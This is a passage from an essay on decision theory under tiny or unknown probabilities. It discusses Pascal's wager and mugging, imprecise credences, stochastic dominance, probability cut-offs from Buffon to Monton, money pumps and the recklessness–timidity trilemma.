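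She can at least test the decision against other cases. With K at 10¹², she must prefer saving 10¹³ lives for certain to a 50% chance of saving 10¹⁶, although the gamble would save 500 times as many lives on average. If she finds that unacceptable, she has a reason to raise the ceiling, but not to any particular level.

When the future might be bad, she needs a floor on utility as well as a ceiling, and the values she chooses can determine whether reducing extinction risk is worthwhile. Wilkinson notes that a curved utility function makes his problem cases comparable, but that whether it favors reducing extinction risk depends on the exact function. Suppose that extinction has a utility of 0, and that survival has a 60% chance of leading to a vast good future and a 40% chance of leading to an equally vast bad one. If the ceiling is 1 and the floor is −1, survival is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2,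 so reducing the risk of extinction is worthwhile. If the floor is −2, because she thinks great suffering matters more than great happiness, survival is worth 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so reducing the risk does more harm than good in expectation.

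## What should one do if the ratio cannot be known?

Suppose a project costs 1 unit and has a probability somewhere between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴ of bringing a reward worth between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ units. The ratio of expected reward to cost could then be anywhere from 10⁻⁶, where the project loses nearly all of its cost in expectation, to 10⁶, where it returns a million times its cost. A planner who can't narrow these ranges still has to accept or reject the project. She could average over the possible ratios, use a decision rule designed for ranges, try to do without probabilities, or replace expected value with a weaker principle.

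### Averaging over the uncertainty

Expected value theory recommends averaging the estimates. If the planner thinks the probability of the reward is equally likely to be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹², her overall probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, and she should act on that. Using only the most credible estimate would be a mistake. Rendall illustrates this with a doctor, Jane, who can relieve a patient's acne with one drug or prescribe another that has a 90% chance of curing it and a 10% chance of killing the patient. Jane should not prescribe the second drug, even though it will probably turn out better.

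Averaging tends to favour long shots, because a ratio can't fall below zero but can be very large. Suppose the planner's uncertainty about the ratio is log-normal, with a median of 10⁻³ and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. She is then 84% confident that the ratio is below 1. But the mean of a log-normal distribution is its median multiplied by about 10 to the power 1.15s², where s is the standard deviation in orders of magnitude. With s = 3, the project is worth on average about 2 × 10⁷ times its cost.

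The next table keeps the median at 10⁻³ and changes only the spread.

| Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Chance that the ratio exceeds 1 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.014 |
| 2 | 7% | 40 |
| 3 | 16% | 2 × 10⁷ |
| 4 | 23% | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

The project looks better the less she knows. In the third row, half of the average comes from ratios above 5 × 10¹⁷, to which she assigns a probability of about one in 400 billion. She could not have based that probability on any evidence.

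Some of those ratios are also impossible. A probability can't exceed 1, so at a cost of 1 the ratio can't exceed the reward. If the reward is known to be 10¹⁰, a ratio of 5 × 10¹⁷ would require a probability of 50 million. Counting every probability above 1 as exactly 1 lowers the average ratio from 2 × 10⁷ to about 190,000, or to about 2,400 if the reward is 10⁶. The planner should still pay in both cases, but the cap can change the decision in others. With a reward of 10⁶, a median probability of 10⁻¹⁶ and the same spread, the cap lowers the average ratio from 2.3 to 0.18, so the planner should no longer pay.

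Treating all the possibilities alike doesn't spare her from choosing a distribution, because there is more than one way to do it. Duncan (2003), in *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal’s Wager?*, considers a probability known only to lie between a and b. If every value in the range is equally likely, the average is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. For the project, that is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it would be practically the same if the lower limit were 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If she instead treats every order of magnitude in the range as equally likely, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Both methods seem impartial, but the first makes the project look nine times as good as the second. Averaging is right if she already has probabilities for the possible ratios, but she can't use it to find out what those probabilities should be.

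### Keeping the probability imprecise

Many philosophers think that evidence this thin doesn't justify a single number. Hájek and Jackson observe that few people could say whether the chance that a neighbour has a can of tuna in the pantry is above or below one half. More computing power wouldn't obviously help. Even *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, in which Elga argues against imprecision, describes cases where a precise degree of belief seems wrong whatever tools the believer has.

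The usual way to represent an imprecise belief is a set of probability functions, each of which gives the proposition one value in the range. Each function also gives every option an expected value, so an option usually has a range of expected values too.

In 2000, Hájek used such ranges against Pascal. Stafforini, in *vague credences*, quotes Hájek as pointing out that Pascal wants his conclusion to hold for every probability except zero. We can think of these probabilities as belonging to different people, or as different ways of making one person's vague opinion precise. If that person's range includes zero, strict atheism is one way of making the opinion precise.

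Wagering for God is still the better choice at every positive real probability in the range. At zero, only the finite values in a godless world count, and wagering against God may have the larger value. In that case, different probabilities in the range support different choices, and Hájek concludes that rationality does not require the wager.

Rinard (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and Imprecise Probability*, accepts that a range of probabilities that includes zero would defeat the wager, but argues that no rational person has such a range for a contingent proposition, one that could be either true or false. According to Neiva's *Pascal's Wager and Decision-making with Imprecise Probabilities*, Rinard relies on the principle that every probability function in the set must make a contingent proposition more probable than a contradiction. Hájek and Jackson note that most philosophers of religion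 think God exists necessarily or not at all, in which case Rinard's principle wouldn't apply.

Duncan's objection avoids that difficulty. Updating can't raise a probability of zero, so the lower end of the range would stay at zero whatever happened. Duncan is not a believer, but he says that a booming voice from above followed by the parting of a sea, in front of many independent witnesses, could change his mind. He also doubts that it could be rational to refuse to spend a penny on a bet that pays $100 million if God exists.

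Excluding a probability of zero saves Pascal's argument only because the reward is infinite. The planner's range already excludes zero, since its lower end is 10⁻¹², and her ratio still runs from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. Hájek and Jackson suggest that a finite reward could replace the infinite one. Pascal's potential audience is finite, so there is a smallest positive probability that any of its members assigns to God's existence, and a large enough finite reward would persuade all of them. However, this requires choosing the reward after learning the probability, as the mugger did with Pascal, and the planner cannot choose her reward.

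### Rules for choosing with a range

Neiva applies five rules to the wager. All five require wagering for God if the range excludes zero. If it includes zero, only maximax, the most optimistic rule, requires it regardless of the finite values. Duncan discusses two more rules. The table below applies all seven to the project and to a second choice, in which 1 unit buys complete protection against a disaster. The disaster has the same range of probabilities and would cost between 10⁶ and 10¹⁰ units, so the range of ratios is the same.

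| Rule | How it chooses | Possible gain | Protection against a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | highest minimum expected value | refuse | pay |
| Maximax | highest maximum expected value | pay | refuse |
| Minimax regret | smallest possible shortfall in expected value from the best option | pay | pay |
| Optimism–pessimism | highest weighted average of the minimum and maximum | pay, unless the maximum's weight is below about one in a million | pay, unless the minimum's weight is below about one in a million |
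| E-admissibility | permits an option that is best at some point in the range | either | either |
| Maximality | permits an option unless one rival beats it throughout the range | either | either |
| Interval dominance | permits an option unless its maximum is below a rival's minimum | either | either |

For the possible gain, refusing is worth zero, while paying has an expected value between about −1 and a million. Under maximin, one refuses because paying could be worth about −1. For the protection, paying is worth exactly −1, while refusing could be as bad as −1,000,000 in expectation, so under maximin one pays. The ratio is the same in both choices, but maximin and maximax treat them differently because these rules depend on how good or bad each option could be, not on the difference between the options.

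E-admissibility and maximality always agree when there are two options, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the probability of rain could be anything from 0 to 1, and someone can have 1 unit if it rains, 1 unit if it doesn't, or 0.4 units for certain. The certain 0.4 is never best, because at least one of the two bets always has an expected value of 0.5 or more, so E-admissibility forbids it. But neither bet is better than it at every probability, so maximality permits it.

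The three permissive rules don't help the planner, since they allow her either to pay or to refuse. They can also be too permissive. Duncan imagines one lottery that pays $3,000 with a probability between 0 and 2/3, and another that pays $5,997 with a probability between 1/3 and 1. The first has an expected value between $0 and $2,000, and the second between $1,999 and $5,997. Duncan uses the example against Hájek's rule, under which the choice is indeterminate because the ranges overlap by a dollar. All three permissive rules likewise allow someone to choose the first lottery, although the second is plainly better.

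Elga's best-known challenge to imprecise probabilities concerns a series of choices. Suppose that one bet wins 15 units if it rains and loses 10 if it doesn't, and a second bet loses 10 if it rains and wins 15 if it doesn't. Together they win 5 units whatever the weather. If someone's probability of rain runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet looks good at one end of the range and bad at the other, so a permissive rule lets her refuse both bets in turn and end up with nothing when she could have had 5 units for certain. Defenders of imprecise probabilities disagree about whether a rule should forbid refusing both. She could avoid missing the sure gain by considering the two bets together, but people who choose among long shots rarely know which bets will come later.

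Maximin gives a definite answer, but sometimes a poor one. Duncan compares a lottery that pays $100 if a red ball comes up and $200 otherwise with one that pays $99 for a red ball and $10,000 otherwise. If nothing is known about the chance of a red ball, maximin favors the first lottery because its worst payout is one dollar higher. Duncan therefore adopts the philosopher John Rawls's conditions for using the rule. The probabilities must be unknown or very insecure, the chosen option must guarantee a satisfactory outcome, and the other options' worst outcomes must be intolerable. Protection against extinction could meet these conditions if it is reliable and cheap. Accepting a stranger's promise of happy days could not, because refusing him leads to no intolerable outcome.

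Even where maximin is appropriate, one still needs the ratio. Duncan considers a version of the wager in which God punishes unbelievers finitely and the range of probabilities for God's existence runs from zero to x. Maximin then permits unbelief only if x is no greater than the loss from false belief divided by the loss from the punishment. If the punishment is a thousand times as bad as false belief, x must be at most 1/1,000. This limit is the break-even probability, c/V, applied to the top of the range instead of to a single probability.

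That makes the comparison easier in one respect, because maximin requires only an upper bound on the risk, which a record of safe trials can supply. But for an untried technology, the upper bound may be close to 1. If failure would be catastrophic, using maximin would then mean rejecting the technology for almost any benefit. Changing the upper bound from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻¹¹ would reverse the choice about the protection under maximin, even though the rest of the range stayed the same.

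### When there is no probability at all

Someone might doubt that the evidence supports even a range. Pascal wrote that reason can decide nothing about God's existence, and some theologians hold that God is entirely beyond human comprehension. Hájek and Jackson compare this to the toss of a coin we know nothing about. If God's existence has no probability, the wager has no expected value, whether the reward is infinite or finite, because there is no probability to multiply the reward by. Expected value theory then gives no reason for or against the project.

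Dominance reasoning needs no probabilities. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. *Pascal's Wager* finds four arguments in Pascal's text, and the argument from expected value is only one of them. Hájek and Jackson point out that doubts about the probability do not affect Pascal's dominance argument. If believers are no worse off than unbelievers when there is no God, and better off when there is one, then wagering for God dominates.

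But the planner's project costs 1 unit, which she loses if the reward never arrives. Neither option dominates, because paying is better if the reward arrives and worse if it doesn't. The same is true of the wager if a religious life leaves a person worse off overall in a world without God. Dominance can justify taking a free lottery ticket, but it can't determine how much a ticket is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Hájek doubts whether even much stronger forms of dominance would make wagering a requirement.

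Another option is precaution, which means avoiding a possible catastrophe without first calculating its probability. The debate over Weitzman's theorem showed that precaution gives no guidance when losses are infinite, but Rendall argues that it can guide decisions when they are finite. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions and continuing them could both lead to permanent ruin, but continuing them is much more likely to do so. If the loss is enormous but finite, continuing them therefore has the larger expected loss.

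Rendall uses this to defend the philosopher Hans Jonas's "imperative of responsibility". Jonas held that when humanity's survival is at stake, well-grounded fears should take priority over hopes, even equally well-grounded ones. Rendall treats this as a standing rule against apocalyptic gambles that applies without a new cost–benefit calculation each time. People who calculate case by case might take such gambles too lightly, so the rule could produce better results on average.

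The rule has to be narrow, or it would forbid almost everything. Jonas counted nuclear reactors among the apocalyptic threats, and Nordhaus worried that similar reasoning could justify preventive wars. Rendall would limit the rule to a few dangers with a well-understood causal mechanism, such as climate change and thermonuclear war. For most other actions, we have no more reason to think acting is dangerous than to think refraining is.

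Rendall admits that some cases are harder to dismiss. Television broadcasts might attract visitors from space, who might save the Earth or destroy it, and the two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal. If destruction seems very slightly more likely, should that decide whether to broadcast *The Simpsons*? Rendall thinks the question sounds absurd partly because we are used to television, but familiarity doesn't show that television is safe.

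Precaution therefore depends on at least a rough comparison of probabilities, and someone who thinks there are no probabilities to compare cannot appeal to it. Even with a comparison, we would know only which option is riskier. To decide how much to spend on avoiding the risk, or how large a benefit to give up, we would also need to know how much riskier it is. And a rule against apocalyptic gambles does not help when both options are such gambles, as when a technology might prevent one catastrophe and cause another.

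### Stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* proposes using probabilities only to check whether one option stochastically dominates another. An option does so if it is at least as likely to reach each level of payoff and more likely to reach at least one. Suppose that one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The second ticket isn't better in every case, since it pays nothing on heads. But both have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the second can pay $2, so the second stochastically dominates the first. It is hard to see any reason to choose the first.

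Nearly all decision theorists agree that one shouldn't choose a stochastically dominated option. Tarsney makes the bolder claim that this is the only requirement, so any other option is permissible. On its own, that seems far too permissive, because it would allow someone to choose a 51% chance of saving ten lives over a 50% chance of saving a thousand, since the first option is more likely to save at least one life.

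Background uncertainty makes the requirement stricter. Someone who cares about the total value in the world doesn't know how much there is apart from her choice. Suppose she can do nothing, or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or losing one. If nothing else matters, neither option dominates, because the gamble is more likely than doing nothing to save two lives and also more likely to lose one. Now suppose she measures the value of the whole world in lives and asks how likely the total is to reach 100.

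The gamble raises the total to at least 100 if it saves two lives and the total would otherwise have been 98 or 99, and drops it below 100 if it costs a life and the total would otherwise have been exactly 100. The two results are equally likely, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching 100 unless a background total of 100 is more probable than 98 and 99 together. The same reasoning applies to every other total. If no total is more than about 1.6 times as probable as the one just below it, the gamble is more likely than doing nothing to reach any given level, and she is required to take it.

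The condition fails for an ordinary bell curve, because far below the centre each total is many times as probable as the one beneath it. It holds for distributions whose tails fall no faster than exponentially, if they are spread out enough. Tarsney argues that anyone who cares about the total value in the world should have a distribution of this kind. The more spread out the background is, the more closely stochastic dominance matches the ranking by expected value.

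A long shot is different because it can improve the outcome only if it succeeds. If it succeeds with probability p, it can't raise the chance of reaching any total by more than p, however large the reward. If taking the gamble sacrifices one life, its failure lowers the chance of reaching a given total by nearly the probability that the background is exactly at that total. So if p is smaller than the probability of the most likely background total, the gamble makes that total less likely to be reached and can't dominate.

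For example, suppose the probability of a background total falls by a factor of about 2.7 for every billion lives it is above or below the best estimate. The table shows the probability above which each theory requires someone to give up one life for the gamble.

| Reward in lives | Expected value | Stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁹ |
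| 10²⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻⁹ |

For modest rewards, the two theories agree. Once the reward is much larger than the spread of the background, increasing it no longer lowers the threshold. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, someone may refuse a reward of 10²⁰ lives, even though its ratio is 100,000. She may also accept it, since neither choice dominates the other. This differs from treating small probabilities as zero, because the same tiny chance would still be better than nothing if it were free.

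Stochastic dominance also works in some cases where expected value doesn't exist. For example, if the total value of the future follows a Cauchy distribution, an action that is sure to add one life's worth of value shifts the curve to the right, which raises the chance of reaching any given level of value. Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, accepts stochastic dominance as a backup for when expected values fail, but calls it absurd as a complete replacement because it leaves too many pairs of options unranked.

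Tarsney assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, so his theory doesn't remove the planner's ignorance. If we measure value in lives and use the background in the table, her project's threshold is between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, depending on the reward. Her probability could be anywhere from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴, so she still can't tell whether she is required to pay. But she needs to know less about the size of a very large reward, because the threshold is the same for 10²⁰ lives as for 10⁵⁸.

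That threshold now depends on the background. If the probabilities of different totals fell off over 10²⁰ lives instead of a billion, a gamble on a reward of that size could be mandatory at a probability of about 10⁻²⁰. So the more uncertain the planner was about the rest of the world, the longer the odds she would have to accept, and she has no better evidence for how widely the totals are spread than for the size of the reward. The theory also assumes that the background is independent of the gamble's reward. This is doubtful for extinction, because facts such as how many digital minds could exist would affect both the reward for survival and the value of the rest of the world.

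## Can one ignore every risk below a fixed probability?

Under small-probability discounting, an agent picks a cut-off, replaces every probability below it with zero, and maximises expected value as usual. If the planner whose probability lies somewhere between 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁴ could treat every probability up to one in 10,000 as zero, her project would count as having no chance of success, and she could keep her money without working out the ratio.

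People already ignore some very small risks. Martin Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, imagines cooking one evening and wondering whether to drive to the shops for a missing ingredient. He would think about the time it takes and whether the shop is open, but not about the chance of killing someone on the way. He knows it could happen, but the risk seems too small to consider.

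### From Bernoulli to Monton

The proposal grew out of a puzzle now called the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. A prize of 2ⁿ dollars has a probability of 1/2ⁿ, so each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds $1 to the expected value, making it infinite. Yet three games in four pay $4 or less, and hardly anyone would give up their savings to play.

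The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who introduced the puzzle, suggested a solution in a 1714 letter quoted by Beckstead and Thomas: cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero". He didn't give a figure there, but others did. The naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000, because that was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within the next day, and healthy men of 56 do not worry about it. Condorcet chose one in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at the ages of 47 and 37, a difference he thought would trouble nobody.

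The modern versions depend less on mortality tables. In 2014 the philosopher Nicholas Smith argued that no real decision requires infinite precision, so in any decision there is some probability below which an outcome need not be considered, though he didn't propose a single figure for all decisions. Bradley Monton, in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), argues that maximising expected utility will in some situations leave people, needlessly and with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Because a person lives only once, she may never receive the rare win meant to make up for her losses. Monton's cut-off is about one in 2 quadrillion, though he lets other people choose differently within reason.

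All three figures give the St Petersburg game a modest price.

| Cut-off | Last prize that counts | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | $8,192 | $13 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | $131,072 | $17 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | about $1.1 quadrillion | $50 |

### Why that number and not another?

Buffon and Condorcet used the same kind of evidence, but their cut-offs differ by a factor of 14. Monton's is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's. Buffon's cut-off rules out the planner's project, but part of her range of probabilities lies above Condorcet's, and all of it lies above Monton's. Even with a cut-off, she would still have to estimate the probability, and she would compare it with both the cut-off and c/V.

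The same is true of Pascal's mugging. Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10¹⁶ of having magical powers, which is just below Monton's cut-off, so by Monton's rule he would keep his wallet. If he had said one in 10¹⁵, the probability would have been above the cut-off, and a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days would have been worth a thousand happy days to him. He could not have determined from his evidence which probability was right.

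Beckstead and Thomas argue that a fixed cut-off causes problems for probabilities both just above and just below it. With a cut-off of 0.00001, an agent who sets no limit on value must still prefer a 0.000011 chance of some vast payoff to any finite good for certain, and that gamble is hardly less objectionable than one at 0.00001. The cut-off also makes a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives no better than a very slightly larger chance of creating one life, if it falls between the two probabilities.

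Defenders' partial answer is that speed limits are arbitrary too. Smith treats the cut-off as one more input to a decision, which a person can adjust until the resulting choices match the preferences she thinks rational. Regulators who set such cut-offs have sometimes based them on the background risks of everyday life. Beckstead and Thomas also mention that the cut-off could be vague. But adjusting the cut-off to fit her preferences can't help a person who doesn't know what to prefer, and making it vague only spreads the abrupt change over a range of probabilities.

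### By the century or by the minute

A risk can also fall above or below the cut-off depending on how someone describes it. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next century, spread evenly over that time.

| Period | Risk | With Buffon's cut-off | With Condorcet's cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Century | 1 in 100 | counts | counts |
| Year | 1 in 9,950 | counts | counts |
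| Month | 1 in 119,000 | ignored | counts |
| Day | 1 in 3.6 million | ignored | ignored |
| Minute | 1 in 5.2 billion | ignored | ignored |

With either cut-off, an operator who decides each morning whether to leave the machine on for one more day would never switch it off. After 10,000 years, the chance of a catastrophe would have reached 63%. Monton's cut-off is so low that this would happen only if the operator decided at intervals shorter than a fifth of a millisecond. The problem is therefore less pressing for him, although a risk can also be divided in ways other than by time.

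Smith gives an example involving a single decision. He wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting. Of the houses like his, one in 10,000 has asbestos in its walls, and half of those contain blue asbestos and half brown, which are equally harmful. Suppose the cut-off is one in 15,000. If he lists blue and brown dust as separate outcomes, each has a probability of one in 20,000 and he may ignore both. If he lists "asbestos dust" as one outcome, its probability is one in 10,000 and he has to count it. Expected value theory gives the same answer however finely he divides the outcomes, because the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that theories that ignore improbable possibilities cannot avoid depending on how one divides those possibilities.

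The division can also be among people. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* takes a case from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in which an asteroid is about to end all life on Earth. A billion people could each build a missile at moderate cost, and each missile would have an independent one-in-a-billion chance of deflecting the asteroid. If they all did, the chance that at least one missile worked would be about 63%. But if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, each person concludes that her own missile is useless, and nobody builds one.

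### When every outcome is improbable

Trying to fix this by applying the cut-off to the finest possible description of the outcomes makes matters worse. Consider a free ticket in a lottery that pays a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,000,000, each with the same probability. The ticket is worth about $500,000, but each prize has a probability of one in a million, so a cut-off of one in 10,000 excludes them all and leaves nothing from which to calculate the ticket's value. The theory gives no answer in ordinary cases either because, as Smith notes, even drilling into a wall has millions of possible results if one records the exact quantity of plaster, wood and concrete that comes out.

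Alexander Pruss has proposed a repair that depends on how good the outcomes are, not on how they are listed. He ranks an option's possible payoffs from worst to best and sets an upper limit at the payoff that the option has only a tiny chance of exceeding, equal to half the cut-off. He counts any better payoff as equal to that limit, does the same at the bottom, and then takes the expected value. In the million-dollar lottery, the 50 largest prizes shrink slightly, the 50 smallest grow slightly, and the ticket is still worth about $500,000. In Pascal's mugging, the 10¹⁸ happy days lie above the upper limit, so paying the mugger counts only as the loss of Pascal's wallet.

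Trimming also solves the asbestos problem. Blue and brown dust are equally bad, so trimming ranks them together and adds their probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar rule called tail discounting, which ignores the extreme payoffs except to break ties. Without a tie-breaker, someone could be indifferent between two anti-asteroid missiles with the same tiny chance of success, even if one also came with a billion-dollar reward for saving the world. But the tie-breaker applies only to exact ties. If one missile is twice as likely to work as another but costs a cent more, and both chances fall below the cut-off, someone following this rule will buy the worse missile to save the cent.

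Trimming also doesn't help the operator who decides each morning about the machine, because on any given day the catastrophe lies in the trimmed part of the ranking. To take it into account, he would have to evaluate a century of decisions together, and neither the cut-off nor the trimming rule determines how many decisions to combine.

### Led through trades to a loss

Some discounters apply the cut-off to each comparison, ignoring the improbable circumstances in which the two options would turn out differently. This can lead them to accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose a discounter's cut-off is one in a million, and she will receive $1 million whichever of 10 million lottery tickets is drawn. A trader offers her a cent to give up the million if ticket 1 is drawn. That has a probability of one in 10 million, so she ignores it and takes the cent. The trader then makes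 the same offer for each of the other tickets in turn. After 10 million trades, she has $100,000 and no chance of the million. She regards every trade as an improvement but prefers her starting position to the final one, so her preferences are cyclical.

Trimming would stop her after five trades, because the chance of losing the million would by then be half the cut-off. But someone who trims can be exploited in another way. *Probability discounting and money pumps* (Kosonen 2024) shows that discounting violates two axioms of expected utility theory, continuity and independence. Independence requires that mixing two options equally with a third doesn't change which is better. A money pump is a series of offers that exploits such a violation. As Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defines it, the victim ends up paying for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in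 advance what choices she would face.

A simple money pump for independence again uses a cut-off of one in a million. The agent will receive $100 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, which has a probability of one in ten. The trader tells her that if the ball is red, he will let her exchange the $100 for a two-in-a-million chance of $1 billion.

1. She works out what she would do after a red ball. Two in a million is above her cut-off, so the long shot would be worth $2,000, and she would make the exchange.
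2. She then looks at the whole plan from the start. A one-in-ten chance of a two-in-a-million chance is one in 5 million, which is below her cut-off. With the exchange, her position is worth nothing.
3. Without the exchange, she has a one-in-ten chance of $100, which is worth $10.
4. She therefore pays the trader $5 to withdraw his offer.

She has paid $5 for a position she could have kept by refusing the exchange. She could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse and keeping to that plan. But if the ball is red, she must then turn down something worth, by her own theory, twenty times what she holds. Kosonen examines several ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the money pump for independence makes discounting less plausible. The objection also applies to other theories that violate independence, including Wilkinson's method for gambles with no expected value. Such traders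 are uncommon, but the pump shows that the discounter's judgement of a long shot depends on when she makes it, which is a problem even if nobody exploits it.

Some lotteries have only improbable outcomes, and nobody should ignore these, so a discounter needs a precise procedure for deciding which improbable outcomes to drop. Cibinel (2023) argues that any such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of ordinary expected value theory or leads to cyclic preferences. The trader with 10 million offers illustrates the cycles. Trimming avoids cycles, but it still requires an agent to give up any finite good for a gamble just above the cut-off. Cibinel argues that one problem or the other remains even if the cut-off varies with the context.

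### Can evidence or error supply the cut-off?

These objections would be somewhat weaker if there were an independent reason to draw the line in a particular place. Rethink Priorities looks for such a reason in the limits of our evidence. It distinguishes a small chance that follows from a well-understood model, such as the chance of a hundred tails in a row, from a small credence that reflects doubt about which model is true. Our evidence about muggers with magical powers is too coarse for us to distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ from one of 10⁻¹⁸. On this account, the cut-off is where a person's evidence stops supporting such distinctions, and she may treat probabilities below it as zero.

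This gives the right answer in several of the hard cases. The anti-asteroid missiles have known chances, so nobody may ignore them, but one may ignore the mugger's promise. The cut-off depends on the evidence, so it is no longer arbitrary. The principles of choice stay the same below it, but a person there lacks the information she would need to apply them.

But being unable to distinguish a probability from zero is no reason to think it is zero. If the planner can't distinguish 10⁻¹² from 10⁻⁴, her evidence supports the larger figure as much as it supports treating the chance as zero. The proposal is also dangerous when the improbable outcome is a disaster. The less people know about a new technology, the coarser their evidence and the higher the cut-off, so the proposal would let them ignore larger risks. Rethink Priorities' reasoning seems to justify disregarding a stranger's promise better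 than it justifies disregarding a danger.

Another approach ties the cut-off to one's own chance of error. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan proposes such a threshold for artificial agents, so that nobody can exploit them with offers like the mugger's. He bases it on what he calls cognitive skepticism, the idea that anyone might be hallucinating or have made a gross mistake in reasoning. If the chance of that is one in a million, it seems pointless to act on a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

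The argument works when a mistake could just as easily favour either option. If Pascal is hallucinating, for example, that gives him no more reason to pay than to refuse. In a safety assessment, however, the possibility of error gives more reason for caution. In Ord and colleagues' example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flawed argument raised a reported risk of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷. Someone who ignored every risk smaller than that chance of error would ignore both the reported risk and the corrected one.

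### Ignoring the abnormal instead of the improbable

Martin Smith thinks probability is the wrong test for which risks to ignore. He would happily drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend's headache, despite a slight risk of a fatal accident. But he would not get the same painkillers by subjecting an innocent person to a "death lottery", in which someone draws a ticket from a barrel and kills the person if it is the marked one. He would refuse however many tickets were in the barrel, even if the lottery was less likely to kill than the drive. No probability cut-off can produce both choices, because one that excludes the risk of the drive must also exclude a smaller risk from the lottery.

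On Smith's account, the two cases differ because a death on the drive would call for a special explanation, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. No such explanation is needed if the marked ticket is drawn, since some ticket had to be. Smith gives each possibility a degree of abnormality, with 0 for the most normal and higher whole numbers for those that would need more explanation. The agent may ignore outcomes above some degree of abnormality and weighs the rest by their probabilities in the usual way.

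Unlike probabilities, degrees of abnormality don't add up. "Blue asbestos or brown asbestos" is exactly as abnormal as the less abnormal of the two, because explaining either one explains the disjunction. So Smith can't ignore both kinds of dust separately unless he can also ignore asbestos dust in general. All the tickets in a lottery are equally normal and one of them must win, so each has abnormality of degree 0 and he can't ignore any of them. However finely he divides the outcomes, there are always some he can't ignore.

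Björn Lundgren and H. Orri Stefánsson have raised three objections, which Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, sets out and answers:

- **Dominance.** Suppose two actions have the same results in all normal circumstances, but one is worse in an abnormal case. The theory permits the worse action. Smith's remedy is to break the tie by ordinary expected utility.
- **Cheap precautions.** Diabetes and Lyme disease are abnormal conditions, so the theory might let people ignore them even though treatment is easy. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. A tick bite or a rash reduces the explanation that Lyme disease would need, and someone with neither may reasonably plan a holiday without considering it.
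- **Severity.** The most extreme risks should never be ignored. Here Smith disagrees. One route to the shops might pass closer to some diplomatic buildings, with a slightly greater chance of hitting an envoy's car and so setting off a nuclear war. He thinks it would be a mistake to let that decide where to buy groceries.

His reply about severity is persuasive in the groceries example, but Smith leaves open another problem with the theory. For example, 20 supports might hold up a roof damaged in an earthquake, which would fall if any one of them failed. Engineers have tested each support, so any failure would be abnormal. A collapse would then be no more abnormal than the failure of a single support, and the theory may allow someone to move into the building without considering it. Yet if each support has an independent 1% chance of failing, the roof has an 18% chance of falling. Many catastrophes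 in complex systems could happen through any one of many failures that would each need explaining. Normality may explain why people ignore some remote possibilities, but it does not provide a probability below which they can ignore every risk.

### What it costs to refuse long shots

A defender of cut-offs might accept all these defects as the price of avoiding fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma makes it possible to say what the price is. Their argument has three steps:

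1. Begin with some finite good for certain.
2. Suppose that a slight fall in the probability of a payoff can always be outweighed by making the payoff large enough. Then there is a second prospect, slightly less probable and better than the first, and a third that is better than the second. Finitely many steps of this kind bring the probability below any positive number one cares to name.
3. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first. So a minute chance of some vast payoff is better than the certain good.

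The argument's conclusion is recklessness. One can avoid it only by rejecting the supposition in the second step, a position called timidity, or by rejecting transitivity. In the example of the devil's tickets, each exchange multiplies the years offered by ten and the probability of getting them by 0.999. The example shows at which exchange someone who ignores small probabilities would stop trading. The last column of the table applies Buffon's cut-off.

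| Exchanges made | Years of life | Probability | Expected years for the discounter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.37 | 3.7 × 10⁹⁹⁹ |
| 9,205 | 10⁹²⁰⁵ | 1 in 9,993 | about 10⁹²⁰¹ |
| 9,206 | 10⁹²⁰⁶ | 1 in 10,003 | 0 |

She gives up a guaranteed year of life and accepts a 99.99% chance of dying that night, which most people would call reckless. Then she refuses an exchange of the same kind as the 9,205 she accepted. She even prefers her original ticket for one year to the one she refused. With Monton's cut-off, she would make 35,214 exchanges before stopping. Discounting therefore still lets her exchanges add up to a reckless gamble before she makes one very timid refusal.

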